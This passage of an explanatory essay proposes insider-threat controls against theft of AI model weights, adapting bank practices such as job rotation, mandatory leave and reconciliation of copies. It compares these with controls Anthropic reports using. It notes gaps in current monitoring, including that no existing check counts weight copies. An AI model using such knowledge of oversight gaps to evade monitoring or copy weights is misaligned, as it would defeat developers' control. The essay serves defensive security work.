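Suppose 20 people can copy weights, the most RAND would allow at SL3. If the developer replaced them all every three years, 60 people would have held that access after the second replacement, at six years. Former holders would lose their logins but remember how the defences work, as Kerviel remembered the middle office's checks.

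Exchanging responsibilities within the group of 20 is a better arrangement. An engineer who manages copies in one data centre could take over another engineer's data centre. A second person would then see the records, and the group would stay the same size. The developer can rotate the reconciliation team more freely, because comparing an inventory with logs takes less specialised knowledge than running the model.

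For someone with a skill that nobody else has, several compensating controls could replace part of a rotation or a full absence:

- The developer suspends her access to weights for two weeks each quarter while she does other work.
- A colleague carries out one of her procedures from written instructions, without asking her for help.
- Someone outside her team reviews a record of her privileged sessions.
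- Engineers build a tool that performs her routine copying, so that she no longer needs to open the files.

The first of these is a desk holiday. The employee's presence at work matters less than a trader's would if the team relies on traffic and login records, because nothing she says can change them. Writing the instructions also protects the developer if she falls ill or resigns, so part of the effort is worthwhile even if she is honest.

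Temporary permissions already provide some of the benefit of leave. If an engineer must request access each day, a 100-day manual theft requires about 100 approvals, so suspending that engineer's access would add little. A developer should start with the administrators who have standing access to storage, keys and logs, because suspending their access would add more.

### What AI developers have tried

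Anthropic has published the most about its controls, several of which could support reconciliation. The company reported in 2025 that introducing egress limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. According to its February 2026 risk report, it also blocks staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes work that comes closer to reconciliation. The company now cryptographically signs all internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It aims, by January 2027, to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

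These checks could show that someone had altered an answer or behaved oddly, but they don't count copies of the weights. Anthropic's 2025 account of security measures doesn't mention mandatory leave, job rotation or reconciliation of copies, though it doesn't list every control.

| Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|
| Egress limits, temporary access and central security logs | In use at Anthropic |
| Blocks on storing weights outside the perimeter | In use at Anthropic |
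| Signed internal traffic | In use at Anthropic |
| Checking that answers came from the right weights | Prototype at Anthropic |
| Central records of all critical development, searched by AI | Anthropic's goal for January 2027 |
| Registry of every place that stores weights | Requested by the EU code |
| Matching every outgoing message to a request | Recommended in research |
| Independent reconciliation of copies with storage, key and network records | Inference from banking |
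| Block leave, with traffic compared before and during it | Inference from banking |
| Rotation within the group that handles weights | Inference from banking |
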